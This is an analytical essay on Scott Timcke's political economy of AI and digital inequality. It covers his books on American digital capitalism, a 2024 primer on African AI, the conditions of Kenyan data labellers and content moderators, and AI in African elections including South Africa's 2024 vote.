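# Scott Timcke on the Political Economy of AI and Digital Inequality in Africa

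## Timcke's career and the two books on American digital capitalism

Scott Timcke is a political economist and sociologist of technology who writes about AI, inequality and democracy. His recent work is mostly about Africa. His central claim is that the effects of a technology depend on who owns it, who does the work behind it and who collects the gains, and that under present ownership digital technology tends to widen inequality. He first developed this argument in two books about the United States, *Capital, State, Empire* (2017) and *Algorithms and the End of Politics* (2021).

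Timcke studied African politics at the University of the Witwatersrand in Johannesburg, then took a doctorate at Simon Fraser University in Canada, where he moved into the study of science and technology, according to his interview with the Leeds University Centre for African Studies, *African Knowledges and Contemporary FinTech in Africa*. He taught communication studies at the University of the West Indies in Trinidad from 2016 to 2019 and became a research associate of the University of Johannesburg's Centre for Social Change in 2020, according to the career list published by the Center for Advanced Internet Studies in Germany during his 2022 fellowship there. He also joined Research ICT Africa, a think tank in Cape Town, where he led projects on information disorder and AI risk, according to his Tech Policy Press profile. His third book, *The Political Economy of Fortune and Misfortune*,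 came out in March 2023, when Research ICT Africa still listed him on its staff pages.

It is less clear which of these posts he still holds, because his biographies differ. In October 2025, Paige Benton (2025) announced a seminar in Johannesburg and introduced Timcke as a senior researcher at Research ICT Africa. The University of Cape Town has since hosted him at its EthicsLab and has two undated profiles of him online. In one, he is a visiting research fellow writing a manuscript called *AI and Democracy*. In the other, he is a visiting scholar who "has held appointments" at the West Indies, Research ICT Africa and Johannesburg, and the manuscript is about capitalist AI and its implications for democratic and authoritarian government. His biography on Africa Is a Country, a website where he published an article in July 2026, mentions the manuscript but no think-tank post. Timcke most likely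 left Research ICT Africa some time after October 2025 and is now based at Cape Town, though none of the biographies says when he left.

### The vocabulary

Political economy is the study of how ownership, work, law and political power together determine who gets what in a society. While an economist might measure whether a ride-hailing app lowers fares, a political economist also asks who owns the software, whether the law counts the drivers as employees, and who had the influence to get the law written that way. Timcke belongs to the Marxist branch of the field, which starts from the claim that workers make things worth more than their wages and the owner of the business keeps the difference, called surplus value. Marxists define class by a person's position in this arrangement rather than by income, so a highly paid software engineer who owns no part of the firm is still a worker.

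Timcke uses "datafication" to mean converting human practices into computational data from which companies can profit, such as a sellable record of someone's morning run. He also applies the word to the campaign to use computation to oversee more of human life. Algorithmic capitalism is capitalism in which data and automated decisions are a main means of organising work and making profit. Timcke does not think it is a new economic system, because owners still live off other people's work, though with a better tool for doing so.

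He also takes the idea of technical code from the philosopher Andrew Feenberg. In this account, every design combines an engineering specification with a social demand, so the priorities of whoever commissioned a machine persist in how it works. On this view, the internet is neither democratic nor authoritarian by nature, and how it works depends a great deal on who pays for it.

### *Capital, State, Empire*

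In his first book, Timcke argues that the United States has long used communication technology as a weapon in the service of capital accumulation, the use of profit to make more profit. He calls the means "digital coercion", which includes mass surveillance, drone strikes and the profiling of dissenters. American companies need open markets, safe supply routes and a compliant workforce. The military secures the first two abroad, the police help with the third at home, and digital tools extend the reach of both. He traces the pattern from the seizure of Indigenous land and slavery to the militarised policing of black Americans and the National Security Agency's surveillance programmes. He notes that the Department of Defense buys more information and communication goods than any other customer in the world. This establishes the military's weight in the industry, but not that profit motivates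 the military, which his thesis also requires.

Reviewers liked the book's theory better than its structure and writing. Sibo Chen (2018), in the *International Journal of Communication*, called it a strong argument against the American security state but complained that the middle chapters only occasionally discuss digital coercion, the book's supposed subject, and that readers without a background in radical political economy would struggle with the jargon. Marc Kosciejew (2018), in the journal *tripleC*, thought the opening critique of digital society was the best part and the rest was closer to an anthology of Timcke's work than to a unified book. He also wanted more careful editing.

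### Consent and the ownership of data

*Algorithms and the End of Politics* is also about the United States. Timcke finished it in June 2020, during Donald Trump's first presidency, and writes as a self-described outsider. By AI he means image recognition and automated scoring, since the public did not yet know chatbots like ChatGPT. His only reason for claiming that the argument applies worldwide is the size of the American economy.

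The book is built on a distinction between the social question and social problems. The social question is how a society should arrange ownership, work and institutions. Social problems are those that officials can measure and manage without changing that arrangement. Timcke argues that datafication keeps turning the social question into social problems.

Privacy is his first example. In late 2017 the fitness app Strava published a world map of its users' exercise, covering two years and some 700 million activities. Security researchers soon found secret military bases and patrol routes on it. Timcke sides with the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci rather than faulting the soldiers for not checking their privacy settings. Tufekci argued that no individual can foresee what pooled data will reveal, so individual consent cannot protect anyone. She treats privacy as something like a public good and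 wants strict rules on how companies collect, store and sell data.

Timcke then goes further than Tufekci. He thinks privacy and consent rules protect the extraction they appear to restrain. People are asked to accept a company's terms, but not whether the company should own the data at all, because the law already treats the data as its property. This reduces a dispute about ownership to a choice of settings, and the company keeps collecting data with the user's permission. Facebook's users write the posts, form the audience for them and generate the data that advertisers pay for. Timcke counts all this as unpaid labour behind a company then worth $445 billion. He grants that people find the service useful, but thinks the bargain is badly skewed.

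He is just as doubtful about technical repairs. The researcher Jenna Burrell gives three reasons algorithms are opaque: companies keep them secret, most people cannot read code, and the mathematics of machine learning is hard for anyone to follow. Her remedies include independent code auditors and broader technical education. Timcke answers that auditors and a more diverse workforce would still work within the same property rules and build what the business required. He thinks training facial recognition software to recognise black faces as accurately as white ones does not address the main question, which is whether police and border agencies should use it at all.

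In apartheid South Africa, the state's racial register assigned each person to a group, which largely determined that person's rights and prospects. The classification was explicit, so its opponents knew what they were opposing. American platforms also sort people, but outsiders cannot see the categories and so cannot contest them.

The Strava case supports Tufekci's half of the argument better than Timcke's. It shows that data expose people collectively, but not that private ownership caused the exposure, since a public agency that released the same map would have revealed the same bases. For the link to class, Timcke relies on a Facebook patent filing for software that would sort users by class. He reasons that banks could use it to steer poor people towards high-interest loans, perhaps based on their parents' credit history. But a patent filing doesn't show that the software was ever built,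 and he names no borrower who was steered this way.

The legal argument also contains a tension. Timcke writes that corporations are "legally compelled to extract profits", which would leave reformers little room. But he also recounts, in his third chapter, how shareholder primacy, the doctrine that a firm exists only to maximise profit, gained ground in American law with the help of some influential academic articles. Legislators could presumably change such a recent doctrine.

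### How numbers displace politics

Timcke's second case is Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy*, an economic theory of why ruling elites sometimes give up power. The model's three main quantities are a society's inequality (θ), the cost of a revolution (μ) and the cost of repression (κ). If θ ≤ μ, the poor would not gain from a revolution, so elites can keep power without repressing, redistributing or democratising.

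If θ > μ, the threat of revolt is real and the elites must respond. At the threshold μ*, the poor find a promise of redistribution just as attractive as revolution, and at κ*, the elites find it just as attractive as repression. Where μ ≥ μ* and κ ≥ κ*, the elites redistribute income, because the promise satisfies the poor and costs the elites less than force. Where μ < μ*, promises don't satisfy the poor, and elites who find repression too costly concede democracy if the poor will accept it. In the remaining cases, the elites repress. Acemoglu and Robinson conclude that democracy emerges only at intermediate levels of inequality.

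Timcke objects that the model treats inequality as a danger to be quantified and leaves out whether it is just. Anyone who disagrees has to dispute a parameter, which takes training that most citizens lack, so an argument about who should have what becomes a technical one. The Hungarian Marxist Georg Lukács called the underlying mistake reification, the habit of treating a relation between people as if it were a thing.

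Gross domestic product is a simpler example. Timcke borrows Thomas Piketty's point that GDP does not account for the depreciation of capital or for profits that flow between countries, so it can make a population look better off than it is. This way of counting was a choice, and it benefits some people and harms others.

The GDP example is sound, but the attack on Acemoglu and Robinson is shakier. Timcke calls their propositions "econometric", but econometrics estimates relationships from data, and these propositions are deduced from assumed preferences. He also needs statistics to rebut their description of American institutions as inclusive. He points out that the richest 1 per cent own roughly 36 per cent of private wealth and that Bill Gates, Jeff Bezos and Warren Buffett together have more than the poorer half of the population. Such figures are useful for starting a political argument,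 and Timcke concedes that numbers have practical value, citing the Millennium Development Goals, the United Nations' anti-poverty targets. His claim therefore holds up only in a narrower form than the chapter's rhetoric suggests, which is that a measure closes off politics when people forget that somebody chose it.

### Misinformation and the social question

After 2016 many American commentators blamed Trump's victory on fake news and Russian interference. Timcke accepts that the Russian state interfered but doubts that it changed much. Google reported $60,000 of Russian advertising, Facebook $100,000 and Twitter $270,000. He suspects the companies of understating the sums, but the research he cites found little measurable effect on the election. He is more interested in why the explanation was so popular.

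Timcke argues that Republicans and Democrats both depend on wealthy donors and protect private profit, so neither can offer voters much on ownership or wages. They distinguish themselves through divisive cultural issues instead. In his account, politicians blame scapegoats for voters' hardship, and people then spread false stories that fit, largely to show whose side they are on. He concludes that misinformation "stems from an active avoidance of the social question".

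He draws his best evidence from the historian W. E. B. Du Bois. In 1860 about five million white Southerners owned no slaves, while some 8,000 slaveholders held a large share of the enslaved. The planters needed allies, so they offered poor whites a status above black people in place of better wages, and they spread doctrines of racial difference through churches, schools and periodicals. After the Civil War they stoked the same resentments to keep white and black workers from uniting. Timcke thinks conservatives repeated this tactic in the twentieth-century Red Scares, when they branded advocates of redistribution as foreign agents.

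This history is a good answer to the claim that political falsehood began with social media, but it does not show that social media make no difference. By the end of the chapter, "misinformation" covers almost any belief that hides a class interest, and a concept that broad cannot explain why some rumours spread and others don't. Timcke even remarks that nobody needs "complicated studies" to understand why people share fake news, but that is a question studies can answer.

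He is also on doubtful ground with Section 230, the American law that shields platforms from liability for what their users post. Timcke suggests that Facebook leaves falsehoods up partly because policing them would cost it this immunity. In fact the law also protects companies that remove material in good faith. (His later research on misinformation in African elections is more concrete.)

### AI and state security

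The last main chapter is about AI and war. Timcke argues against analysts such as Nicholas Wright, who expects the century to be defined by a struggle between liberal democracy and "digital authoritarianism", in which AI allows repressive states to grow rich without giving up control. Timcke considers this technological determinism, the belief that a technology has its effects regardless of the institutions that use it. He also thinks this view focuses on conflict between states and overlooks the companies that compete and cooperate across borders.

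Timcke examines what the American military was doing, including Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used machine learning to identify targets in drone footage. Google won a contract under the programme in September 2017. About 4,000 employees signed a petition against it, and Google announced that it would not renew the contract when it ended in March 2019. Timcke sees the episode as a lesson in class, because well-paid engineers found out that they did not decide what the firm built. He also thinks it shows how little one firm's withdrawal changes, since Microsoft and Amazon kept working for the military.

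In Syria, American forces combined social media posts with other intelligence to find and strike targets faster. In Niger, the book's main African case, the United States was building a drone base at Agadez at a reported cost of $110 million. American forces began flying armed drones in the country in early 2018, a few months after an ambush killed four American soldiers and at least four Nigeriens. Timcke argues that the military tests its systems in places where journalists and legislators seldom look, and that local civilians carry the risk. Because engineers cannot fully explain how such systems reach a decision, everyone involved can easily disclaim responsibility. In the conclusion, he warns that governments may one day use at home what they have tested abroad.

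Maven and the drone base are matters of record, but the claim that Niger was a testing ground for AI is unconfirmed. Timcke writes only that it is "likely" that weapons like those in Syria were in use there. He does document a drone war in Niger with very little public scrutiny. His broader conclusion, that "a new kind of communication preserves an old kind of polity", does not depend on whether Niger was a testing ground.

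### "The end of politics" and its critics

Timcke uses "politics" to mean open dispute about how to arrange society, including who owns what. Politics in this sense could end even if elections continued. Automated systems would take over decisions about credit, policing or borders, their owners would keep the rules secret, experts would argue about accuracy, and citizens would have nowhere to challenge the arrangement itself. He describes this as a risk and concedes that debate may well continue, but people would lose the ability to act on its outcome in ways that conflict with the interests of capital. He does not think this is inevitable, writing that no sociological law makes algorithmic life discriminatory, and he puts his hopes in workers' democracy and the revival of American socialism.

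Juan M. del Nido, an anthropologist of technology at Cambridge, wrote in the *LSE Review of Books* that he had to piece that definition of politics together. He called the title misleading, since algorithms go unmentioned for most of the book and do not appear in the index. The fourth chapter, for instance, is largely about the Democratic Party's presidential contests. He found "unfreedom", "populism" and "fascism" too vague to be very useful, and noted that Timcke never fully explains "progressive neoliberal", his label for the liberals he attacks throughout. Del Nido still thought the main argument timely and original, and the pages on privacy and consent especially strong.

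Katrina Nicole Matheson, in the journal *Science & Technology Studies*, objected that the book lacked the empirical and ethnographic detail of writers such as Virginia Eubanks, who studied how automated systems treat the poor. She thought it read more like a political manifesto. She pointed out that predictive policing, automated sentencing and the algorithmic screening of welfare applicants would all have supported Timcke's case, and that he passed over them in favour of Mark Zuckerberg's slogans. But she agreed with him that scholars of algorithms cannot leave class out, and saw support for this in the new union at an Amazon warehouse in New York, which the company had spent more than $4 million trying to prevent.

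Neither review appeared with a reply from Timcke, though he partly answers them in advance in the book's introduction. He says that getting the concepts right matters more than arguing over the accuracy of descriptions, because concepts determine which facts people look for. That would be a fair defence of a purely theoretical book, but it is a poor defence of this one, which also makes factual claims about lenders, platforms and weapons. Reviewers made much the same complaint about both books. They admired the opening chapter of theory but had trouble finding the digital technology in what followed.

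Some of the argument holds up against the criticism. Individual consent is a weak protection when the harm arises from pooled data, and the choice of what to measure is political. A reader can accept both points without being a Marxist. The idea that owners decide what gets built, and so shape what the rest of society can choose, is plausible, and the Maven affair partly supports it. Timcke's strongest claim, that no reform short of changing ownership can reach the problem, remains unproven. To test it, he would have to compare countries with different laws and patterns of ownership. He notes that such comparisons show that institutions matter, but nearly all his cases come from one country.

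Timcke told the Leeds University Centre for African Studies that after two books on American imperialism he "felt compelled" to ask what the same international climate meant for African development. He began with mobile money and digital banks in Kenya and South Africa, and the primer on African AI followed in 2024.

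## The 2024 primer on the political economy of African AI

During a fellowship at the University of Leeds in 2021, Timcke studied M-Pesa, a service that lets Kenyans store and send money by phone, and TymeBank, a digital bank in South Africa. The World Economic Forum and Meta were promoting connectivity and access to finance as ways to create wealth in Africa. Timcke told the Leeds University Centre for African Studies that this optimism overlooked scholarship showing that some places are poor because others are rich. He turned instead to Kwame Nkrumah, Ghana's first president, who used the word "neocolonialism" to describe outsiders directing the economies of legally independent countries.

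Timcke's evidence for a colonial pattern is debt. He argues that the companies use their code and their analysis of customer data, the sort of processing that automated credit scoring depends on, to encourage customers to borrow, and that this debt continues an older drain of wealth from Africa. But he gives no loan volumes, interest rates or shareholdings in the interview. Debt owed to a lender in the same country is not colonial in itself, so the claim depends on who finally collects the interest. It would also help to know what the same borrowers previously paid moneylenders.

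In April 2023 Timcke published an essay about AI on Africa Is a Country, "The valley is getting wider and deeper". AI researchers use "alignment" for the problem of making a system pursue the goals that people intend for it. Timcke asks which people, and whether they will align AI to promote human rights or to defend private property and exploitation. The question is fair because a system that does exactly what its owner wants can still harm everyone else. But the two purposes are less separate than he suggests, since the Universal Declaration of Human Rights includes a right to own property, and a system that its owners could not control would serve neither purpose.

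### A textbook for policy researchers

The following year Timcke and four co-authors, Sandra Makumbirofa, Andrew Rens, Nawal Omar and Hanani Hlomani, completed *The Political Economy of African AI*, a 44-page primer for Research ICT Africa. It grew out of an internal seminar series in which Timcke introduced the think tank's staff, who came from several disciplines, to the main texts of political economy. The primer is intended for policy researchers and policymakers, according to Research ICT Africa's announcement, *A new primer on the political economy of African AI*.

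The primer synthesizes existing theory and reporting and contains no new data. It describes political economy as "less a set of testable economic propositions than a theoretical framework", which makes its overall argument hard to refute, although many of its individual claims are factual and can be checked. Some are wrong. The primer attributes ChatGPT to Microsoft and credits the Obama administration with a committee founded in June 2018, when Donald Trump was president. Neither error affects the argument, but a reader new to the subject would not notice them.

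### The digital inequality paradox

In her foreword, Alison Gillwald, then the executive director of Research ICT Africa, describes what she calls the digital inequality paradox, in which digital inequality widens as more people come online. Each new user narrows the gap between the connected and the unconnected, but Gillwald is concerned with what people can do once they are connected. Many only consume a few basic services, while a much smaller group has the money and skills to use the technology productively, and a few of its members become richer than whole countries. She expects this to increase social and economic inequality more broadly.

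Gillwald gives no figures for this in the foreword, but more recent data show how little of the industry is African. Okolo (2026), in *Strategic Geopolitical Competition and Africa’s AI Future*, reports that African start-ups received $14 million of the $47.8 billion that venture capitalists invested in AI companies in the third quarter of 2025, or 0.03 per cent. She also cites a United Nations estimate that only about 5 per cent of African AI researchers have the computing power they need, while the rest rely on shared or free tools. These figures support Gillwald's claim about concentration, but they do not show that the gap grew because more people came online. To show that, researchers would have to track productive use in the same countries over several years.

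### How value leaves the continent

Timcke and colleagues begin their causal argument with data, which AI companies need in large quantities and treat as private property once collected. They object that data are unlike ordinary goods. Data are non-rivalrous, so one person's use leaves just as much for everyone else. Timcke and colleagues also call data naturally non-excludable, meaning that it is hard to keep other people from using them. On this view, companies need the law to make data scarce, and some now claim databases of millions of items as trade secrets, a protection that once covered things like formulae. Timcke and colleagues doubt that such claims will hold up in court.

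The primer is right that data are non-rivalrous, but a company can easily exclude others by keeping the data on its own servers. Abolishing the company's legal claim would therefore not give others access unless the law also required it to share. Sharing is not always desirable, because the primer also calls for people to control their personal data, and a patient's medical records cannot be both under the patient's control and free for common use.

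Research ICT Africa's *Five things to know about the political economy of AI*, a post drawn partly from the primer, contains a similar muddle. It cites Worldcoin, which encouraged Kenyans to scan their eyes in return for cryptocurrency, as an example of a company that lacked openness. Yet it also criticises "overbearing data protection laws", when data protection is the obvious defence against such a scheme.

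The authors care about ownership mainly because it brings control rights, the power to decide which AI products to build, where to deploy them and on what terms. Investors compete with one another, but together their decisions shape the whole economy. The primer's best illustration is Google, whose founders had a better way to search the web but no clear plan for making money. Their investors pressed them until they adopted advertising, which most other internet companies then copied. The authors also mention Thawte, a South African company that the American firm VeriSign bought for $575 million. They argue that South Africa lost the skills and learning that would have spread from an innovative local firm, though they do not weigh the sale price against that loss.

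According to the primer, a "global capitalist class" holds these control rights. That leaves out much of what is happening in Africa, where states also decide what gets built. Okolo describes Chinese state investment in data centres and power plants, a pledge of more than $400 million from Huawei, and a $1 billion plan by the United Arab Emirates to expand AI infrastructure and services on the continent. The primer discusses Chinese state capitalism in a later chapter but does not revise its account of control rights to fit it.

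The owners depend on labour that customers rarely see. Companies trained generative AI on the work of artists, writers and programmers, often without their consent. Workers in poorer countries label text and images and check the models' output. The primer borrows the word "fauxtomation" for the practice of hiding human work in products sold as automatic.

The primer discusses minerals because AI needs chips, servers and batteries, which require cobalt, copper, lithium, platinum and other metals that Africa has in quantity. It cites child labour in Congolese mines, environmental damage, corruption and the financing of armed conflict. These abuses are real, but the primer doesn't estimate how much of this mining is due to AI. The same metals go into phones and electric cars, and the cobalt rush began years before chatbots became popular. The primer calls AI "a key driver" of extraction without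 enough evidence to support the claim.

Unequal exchange is the theory that trade between high-wage and low-wage countries transfers value from the poorer to the richer. To use invented numbers, suppose a worker in Nairobi and another in California can each label 100 passages an hour equally well, but the first earns $2 an hour and the second $20. Outsourcing firms compete for contracts, which pushes the price of Kenyan labels down towards the Kenyan wage. An American company then pays a little over $2 for an hour of labelling that would cost it $20 at home. Kenyans have to export about ten hours of labelling to buy one hour of the same work from California, even though nobody forced the sale and the market set the price.

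Many economists would answer that wages are low in Nairobi because the rest of the economy is less productive, and that workers take these jobs because their alternatives are worse. Both points can be true without settling the dispute, since the theory is about how the two sides divide the gains, not whether there are any. Showing that the division is unfair in AI would require comparing productivity, wages and prices on both sides, which the primer does not attempt.

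The theory is also hard to reconcile with the primer's account of class. In the chapter on capitalism, workers everywhere are on the same side because owners pay them all less than the value of what they make. In the passage on unequal exchange, workers and consumers in rich countries gain at the expense of producers in poor ones. Together, these accounts imply that a software engineer in San Francisco is exploited by her employer but also benefits from low pay in Nairobi. That may well be true, but it makes an alliance between her and workers in Nairobi much harder, and the primer does not discuss this problem.

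### Four questions about the Kenyan labellers

Timcke and colleagues recommend that researchers plan their studies around four questions from Henry Bernstein, a scholar of agrarian change: who owns the resources, who does the work, who receives the income, and how the recipients use it. The primer does not work through an example, but a case it cites elsewhere suits the method well. Perrigo (2023) reported in the TIME article *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* that OpenAI used outsourced workers in Kenya to make ChatGPT less toxic.

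OpenAI owned the model. Sama, a San Francisco company with staff in Kenya, Uganda and India, held the contract and employed the workers, who had no claim on the finished product. They read tens of thousands of lines of text and labelled what was harmful. OpenAI confirmed that the workers had helped to build a tool that tags problematic content. The primer describes such work as part of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge a model's answers and developers train it on those judgements. Labelling text for a filter is a different job, although it can be just as distressing.

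For this the workers earned between $1.32 and $2 an hour, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI underpaying Kenyan workers who are making platform less toxic* (2023), a summary of the TIME investigation. Sama advertised itself as an "ethical AI" company that had helped more than 50,000 people out of poverty. Both claims can be true, because a job can pay better than the local alternatives and still give the worker a tiny share of what the product earns. The primer's definition of exploitation does not distinguish the Kenyan workers from the engineers at OpenAI, because it covers both. The Kenyan case differs in its low pay, psychological harm and lack of bargaining power.

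Bernstein's last question is about consumption and investment. Wages at this level leave the labellers little to invest, while the companies at the top of the chain decide where to send the next contract. In April 2026, for example, Sama announced that it would lay off 1,108 people in Nairobi after losing its contract with Meta, according to Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026). It had tried and failed to persuade Meta to keep the work there. By November Sama was closing altogether, and Perrigo (2026), in *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits*, reported that it had written to its creditors to say that it was selling off its assets.

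Content moderators, who review violent and sexual posts for social media platforms, brought some of the lawsuits. In *Flows Before Borders*, Gagliardone (2026) describes ten-hour shifts under digital surveillance, pay at a fraction of European or American rates, and workers who developed post-traumatic stress disorder. Daniel Motaung sued Sama and Meta, and Kenyan courts ruled against Meta in a decision Gagliardone calls unprecedented. *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators* (Ngugi, 2026) reports that the moderators were still pressing Meta in November 2026 over the damage to their mental health. More than 100 former workers are also seeking redress for what they describe as exploitative conditions, according to Nabiswa in *Outsourcing boom faces scrutiny over cost of digital labour*.

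Workers in Kenya still label data, often for just a few dollars a day, as Koebler (2026) found in *'AI Is African Intelligence'*. He interviewed Michael Geoffrey Asia, who spent eight hours a day annotating pornography for an AI company, then worked a second job as the human behind AI sex chatbots, adopting personas assigned by an algorithm. The chatbot work is a clear case of fauxtomation. Asia developed insomnia and post-traumatic stress, left the industry and became secretary general of the Data Labelers Association, which campaigns for better pay, mental health care and an end to strict non-disclosure agreements.

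The primer argues that workers have leverage because they can withhold their skills. Kenya only partly supports this. Workers organised and won in court, but their employer, Sama, then lost its largest reported contract of the year and folded. Sama blamed the lawsuits, but a company in liquidation has reasons to blame its former staff, and it had lost Meta's business months earlier. Either way, the workers did not have the client's option of leaving. *AI's Dark Secrets* (2026), in the Cairo Review of Global Affairs, calls for multinational corporations to protect data workers and answer for their wellbeing. Sama's former staff need such a rule now that the company is closing, because they may have nobody to pursue except its clients.

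### Remedies

The primer's main proposal is data justice, which means fairness in how people are represented, harmed and rewarded through data. Privacy law mostly restricts what companies may do with an individual's information. Timcke and colleagues want to add collective rights and economic claims, so that groups whose data make AI valuable also share in the value. This addresses the weakness Timcke found in individual consent in his book about America. But the primer does not specify who would hold a collective right, whether a union, a village or a government, or how to calculate the share. It states instead that "much of this can be accomplished by ending exploitation across the world", which assumes away the problem.

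They also favour digital public goods, such as data and software that anyone may use, and ask what policies would allow countries to produce them. A related idea is an international treaty for the public domain. It would stop companies from seeking exclusive rights over what AI systems generate through whichever international body is most likely to grant them.

The primer gives taxation less attention than one would expect. It explains how large technology companies book their profits in tax havens and how the United States opposed digital taxes in France, India and Australia, but it mentions taxing AI companies only in a closing list of topics for further study. It instead makes a larger demand, that the Global North transfer funds to the Global South as redress and reparations. African governments would use the money for social policies that protect their citizens from the disruption AI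 may cause. The primer does not specify an amount or an institution to collect it, or explain why governments that resist a modest tax on their companies would agree to reparations.

### Disputes over the argument

Gillwald writes in the foreword that AI is "by design a closed, elitist, and highly concentrated technology". The second chapter argues that AI has no inherent political meaning, much as Timcke had argued of the internet, and can serve revolutionaries as well as reactionaries, as newspapers have. The chapter adds that AI is never neutral, since each system favours some groups over others. The foreword and the chapter are compatible if "by design" refers to the choices of the present owners, which other owners could reverse. Gillwald does say that AI could benefit Africa and promote economic justice. The primer's own proposals require this reading, because digital public goods would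 be a futile remedy if closure were built into the technology.

The primer's view of history is open to similar doubt. It describes AI as arguably a new mode of production, but also as "not a break with history". Marxists use "mode of production" for whole economic systems such as feudalism and capitalism, so a new one would be about as large a break as their theory allows. In his 2021 book, Timcke treated algorithmic capitalism as the old system with better tools, which is easier to defend.

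The primer admits that copyright is harder to resolve. It objects that companies trained AI on creative work without permission. A strict rule against this, though it might seem just, could protect the largest companies from African competition, because Big Tech can afford to buy licences or risk being sued, while African developers have far smaller resources. A loose rule would leave African writers and artists unpaid. The primer raises this question without answering it. The passage is one of the better ones in the primer because it shows that legislators can know who owns something and still not know what to do about it.

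The Atlantic Council's *Engaging generative artificial intelligence in African development* (2025), an issue brief from an American think tank, is more hopeful. It says generative AI has great potential for Africa "from classrooms to farming communities". This is plausible where teachers and agricultural advisers are scarce but phones are common. Gillwald might reply that the users would only be consuming a service that someone else owns, but her contrast between passive consumers and productive users is too sharp. A farmer who saves a crop with a chatbot's advice has used it productively without owning any part of it. The brief leaves open whether the promised abundance will reach everyone, which is also the chief concern in the primer. The main disagreement is over whether good policy can spread the gains without a change in ownership.

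Gagliardone, who studies media and technology at the University of the Witwatersrand, argues instead that people who write about Africa and AI too often define the continent by what it lacks. His counterexamples include Celtel's One Network, which in 2007 let subscribers in East and Central Africa cross borders without changing SIM cards or paying for roaming, about a decade before the European Union managed something similar. He also describes African researchers who train language models on whole families of related languages because no single language has enough text. When he asked colleagues in Europe whether they had tried this with Spanish, Portuguese, Italian and French, they always said no.

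Gagliardone still calls the political economy of generative AI "extractive and hard to defend", so he shares much of the primer's diagnosis, but he disagrees with it about data. In 2021 the South African government proposed making data generated in the country South Africa's property, and by 2024 it had dropped the idea. Gagliardone suspects corporate lobbying was the reason but thinks the proposal was mistaken anyway, because data are worth little to anyone who lacks the means to use them, and the big companies would have plenty without South Africa's. He would rather African countries pooled selected data on health, farming or language. If he is right, the primer starts in the wrong place, and its argument about control rights and investment is stronger than its argument about who owns data.

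Other writers object to the idea of development itself. The Global Center on AI Governance's *Development Knowledge Politics and Imagining the Future of AI in Africa* traces the problem to President Harry Truman, who after the Second World War reduced the varied societies of the Global South to a single condition of "underdevelopment" and prescribed more production as the cure. The primer also cautions against trusting promises that AI will help Africa to "catch up". But it still divides countries into developed and developing, and it presents Africans mostly as people acted on by the world economy.

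Timcke has since conceded part of this. In *The stories shaping Africa's AI future*, published by Africa Is a Country in July 2026, he and Anye-Nkwenti Nyamnjoh of the University of Cape Town write that anti-colonial accounts of AI can flatten differences within Africa and "externalize agency too completely". The primer contains little about Africans who profit from the present arrangement, such as the politicians who champion technology projects for prestige and the entrepreneurs who court them. Both groups appear briefly in its chapter on ideology, which could also have applied Bernstein's four questions to them.

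## AI, elections and the media in African democracies

The primer is mostly about foreign companies, while Timcke's writing on democracy pays more attention to what African governments and parties do with AI. Research ICT Africa's *Considerations for African democrats about AI*, which introduces a report, mainly argues that AI aids both the advance of democracy in some African countries and its retreat in others. By "African democrats" it means advocates of universal suffrage, political participation and human rights, particularly those who do not work in technology policy.

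Timcke and Hanani Hlomani, a technology lawyer who also co-wrote the primer, almost certainly wrote the report, though the announcement names no author. In *AI and the Future of Democracy in Africa*, Timcke and Hlomani (2024) describe "our report" in nearly the same words. They give it the title that appears on Research ICT Africa's *How might AI reshape democracy on the African continent?*, which credits them with a 70-page study, *Decoding the Ballot*. The citation there says February 2023, but the year may be wrong, because Timcke and Hlomani still called the study recent a year later. In between, they and their colleague Zara Schroeder gave a seminar on it, which Stellenbosch University's *Decoding the Ballot* (2023) advertised.

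### Two directions for the same technology

Timcke and Hlomani expect AI to "reconstitute rather than overhaul" political structures, because earlier technologies did the same. An independent electoral commission might use it to check the voter roll, while a government that persecutes its opponents can use facial recognition to find them. Timcke and Hlomani write that Uganda was already doing this and that Zimbabwe might follow. International IDEA's *What does electoral AI look like in practice?* gives more hopeful examples, such as Nigeria's electronic system for accrediting voters and the WhatsApp chatbots that Kenya's electoral commission developed for voter education.

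Foreign companies complicate both cases because they own the platforms where Africans argue about politics online, and their ranking algorithms affect which posts people see. In *Africa, AI and the need to go beyond token democracy*, Research ICT Africa's account of a talk he gave in Florida in April 2024, Timcke argues that these companies have made falsehood profitable by selling attention. Generative AI makes fabricated images and text cheaper to produce, and biased training data can reproduce social inequalities in ways that users don't notice. He adds that rivalry between the United States and China affects which systems African countries get and whether Africans have any rights to control them.

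In the talk, Timcke's remedies include a global minimum corporate tax and elections that are less winner-take-all, so that parties have less to gain from manipulation. The second idea is sensible when the tools of manipulation are cheap and hard to ban, but it is unlikely to be enough. South Africa already elects its parliament by proportional representation, and its 2024 campaign was still full of false claims.

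The claim that AI serves both democracy and its enemies is hard to refute, but it is useful only if someone can explain what determines which side benefits more. The digital rights organisation CIPESA gives a partial answer in its *2025 State of Internet Freedom In Africa Report*, which found that strong democracies generally get better results from AI and that wealth also determines what a country can develop and adopt. Timcke and Hlomani make a more testable claim when they write that AI is "not yet a primary threat" to the democratic process, though it could soon become one. They cite a Kenyan slogan, "Vitu kwa ground", which roughly means that things are different on the ground. Candidates who are popular online still need an organisation that gets people to the polls.

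### South Africa's 2024 election

On 29 May 2024 the African National Congress (ANC) lost the parliamentary majority it had held since 1994. Timcke appears to have published only commentary on this election, not a study with his own data. In February, Timcke (2024) predicted in *Dirty data tricks could undermine SA's election integrity* that parties would use bots and crude fakes but that no extensive information operation would do real harm. He reasoned that domestic issues would dominate, that foreign agencies might not understand the country's many cultures, and that a stable South Africa suited everyone.

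After the vote, he told Context's *Lies, damned lies and dodgy data* that most South African politics happens away from online platforms, and that researchers still need to follow newspapers, television and radio. He traced disinformation to voters' alienation and wanted efforts against it to address inequality too. His 2021 book had similarly traced American misinformation to the avoidance of the social question.

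His prediction held up fairly well, at least for AI. *Lessons learned from South Africa's 2024 elections* (2024), by DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, found far less AI-made material than ordinary disinformation, and no evidence that it affected the result. One fake video showed Joe Biden threatening sanctions if the ANC won. In another, Donald Trump endorsed uMkhonto weSizwe (MK), the new party of former president Jacob Zuma. Zuma's daughter shared the Trump clip with laughing emojis, and it received more than 150,000 views. Other users then made fakes in which Trump endorsed two rival parties. One of the campaign's most persistent rumours, that the votes of people who stay at home go to the ANC, did not depend on AI and had been online since at least 2011.

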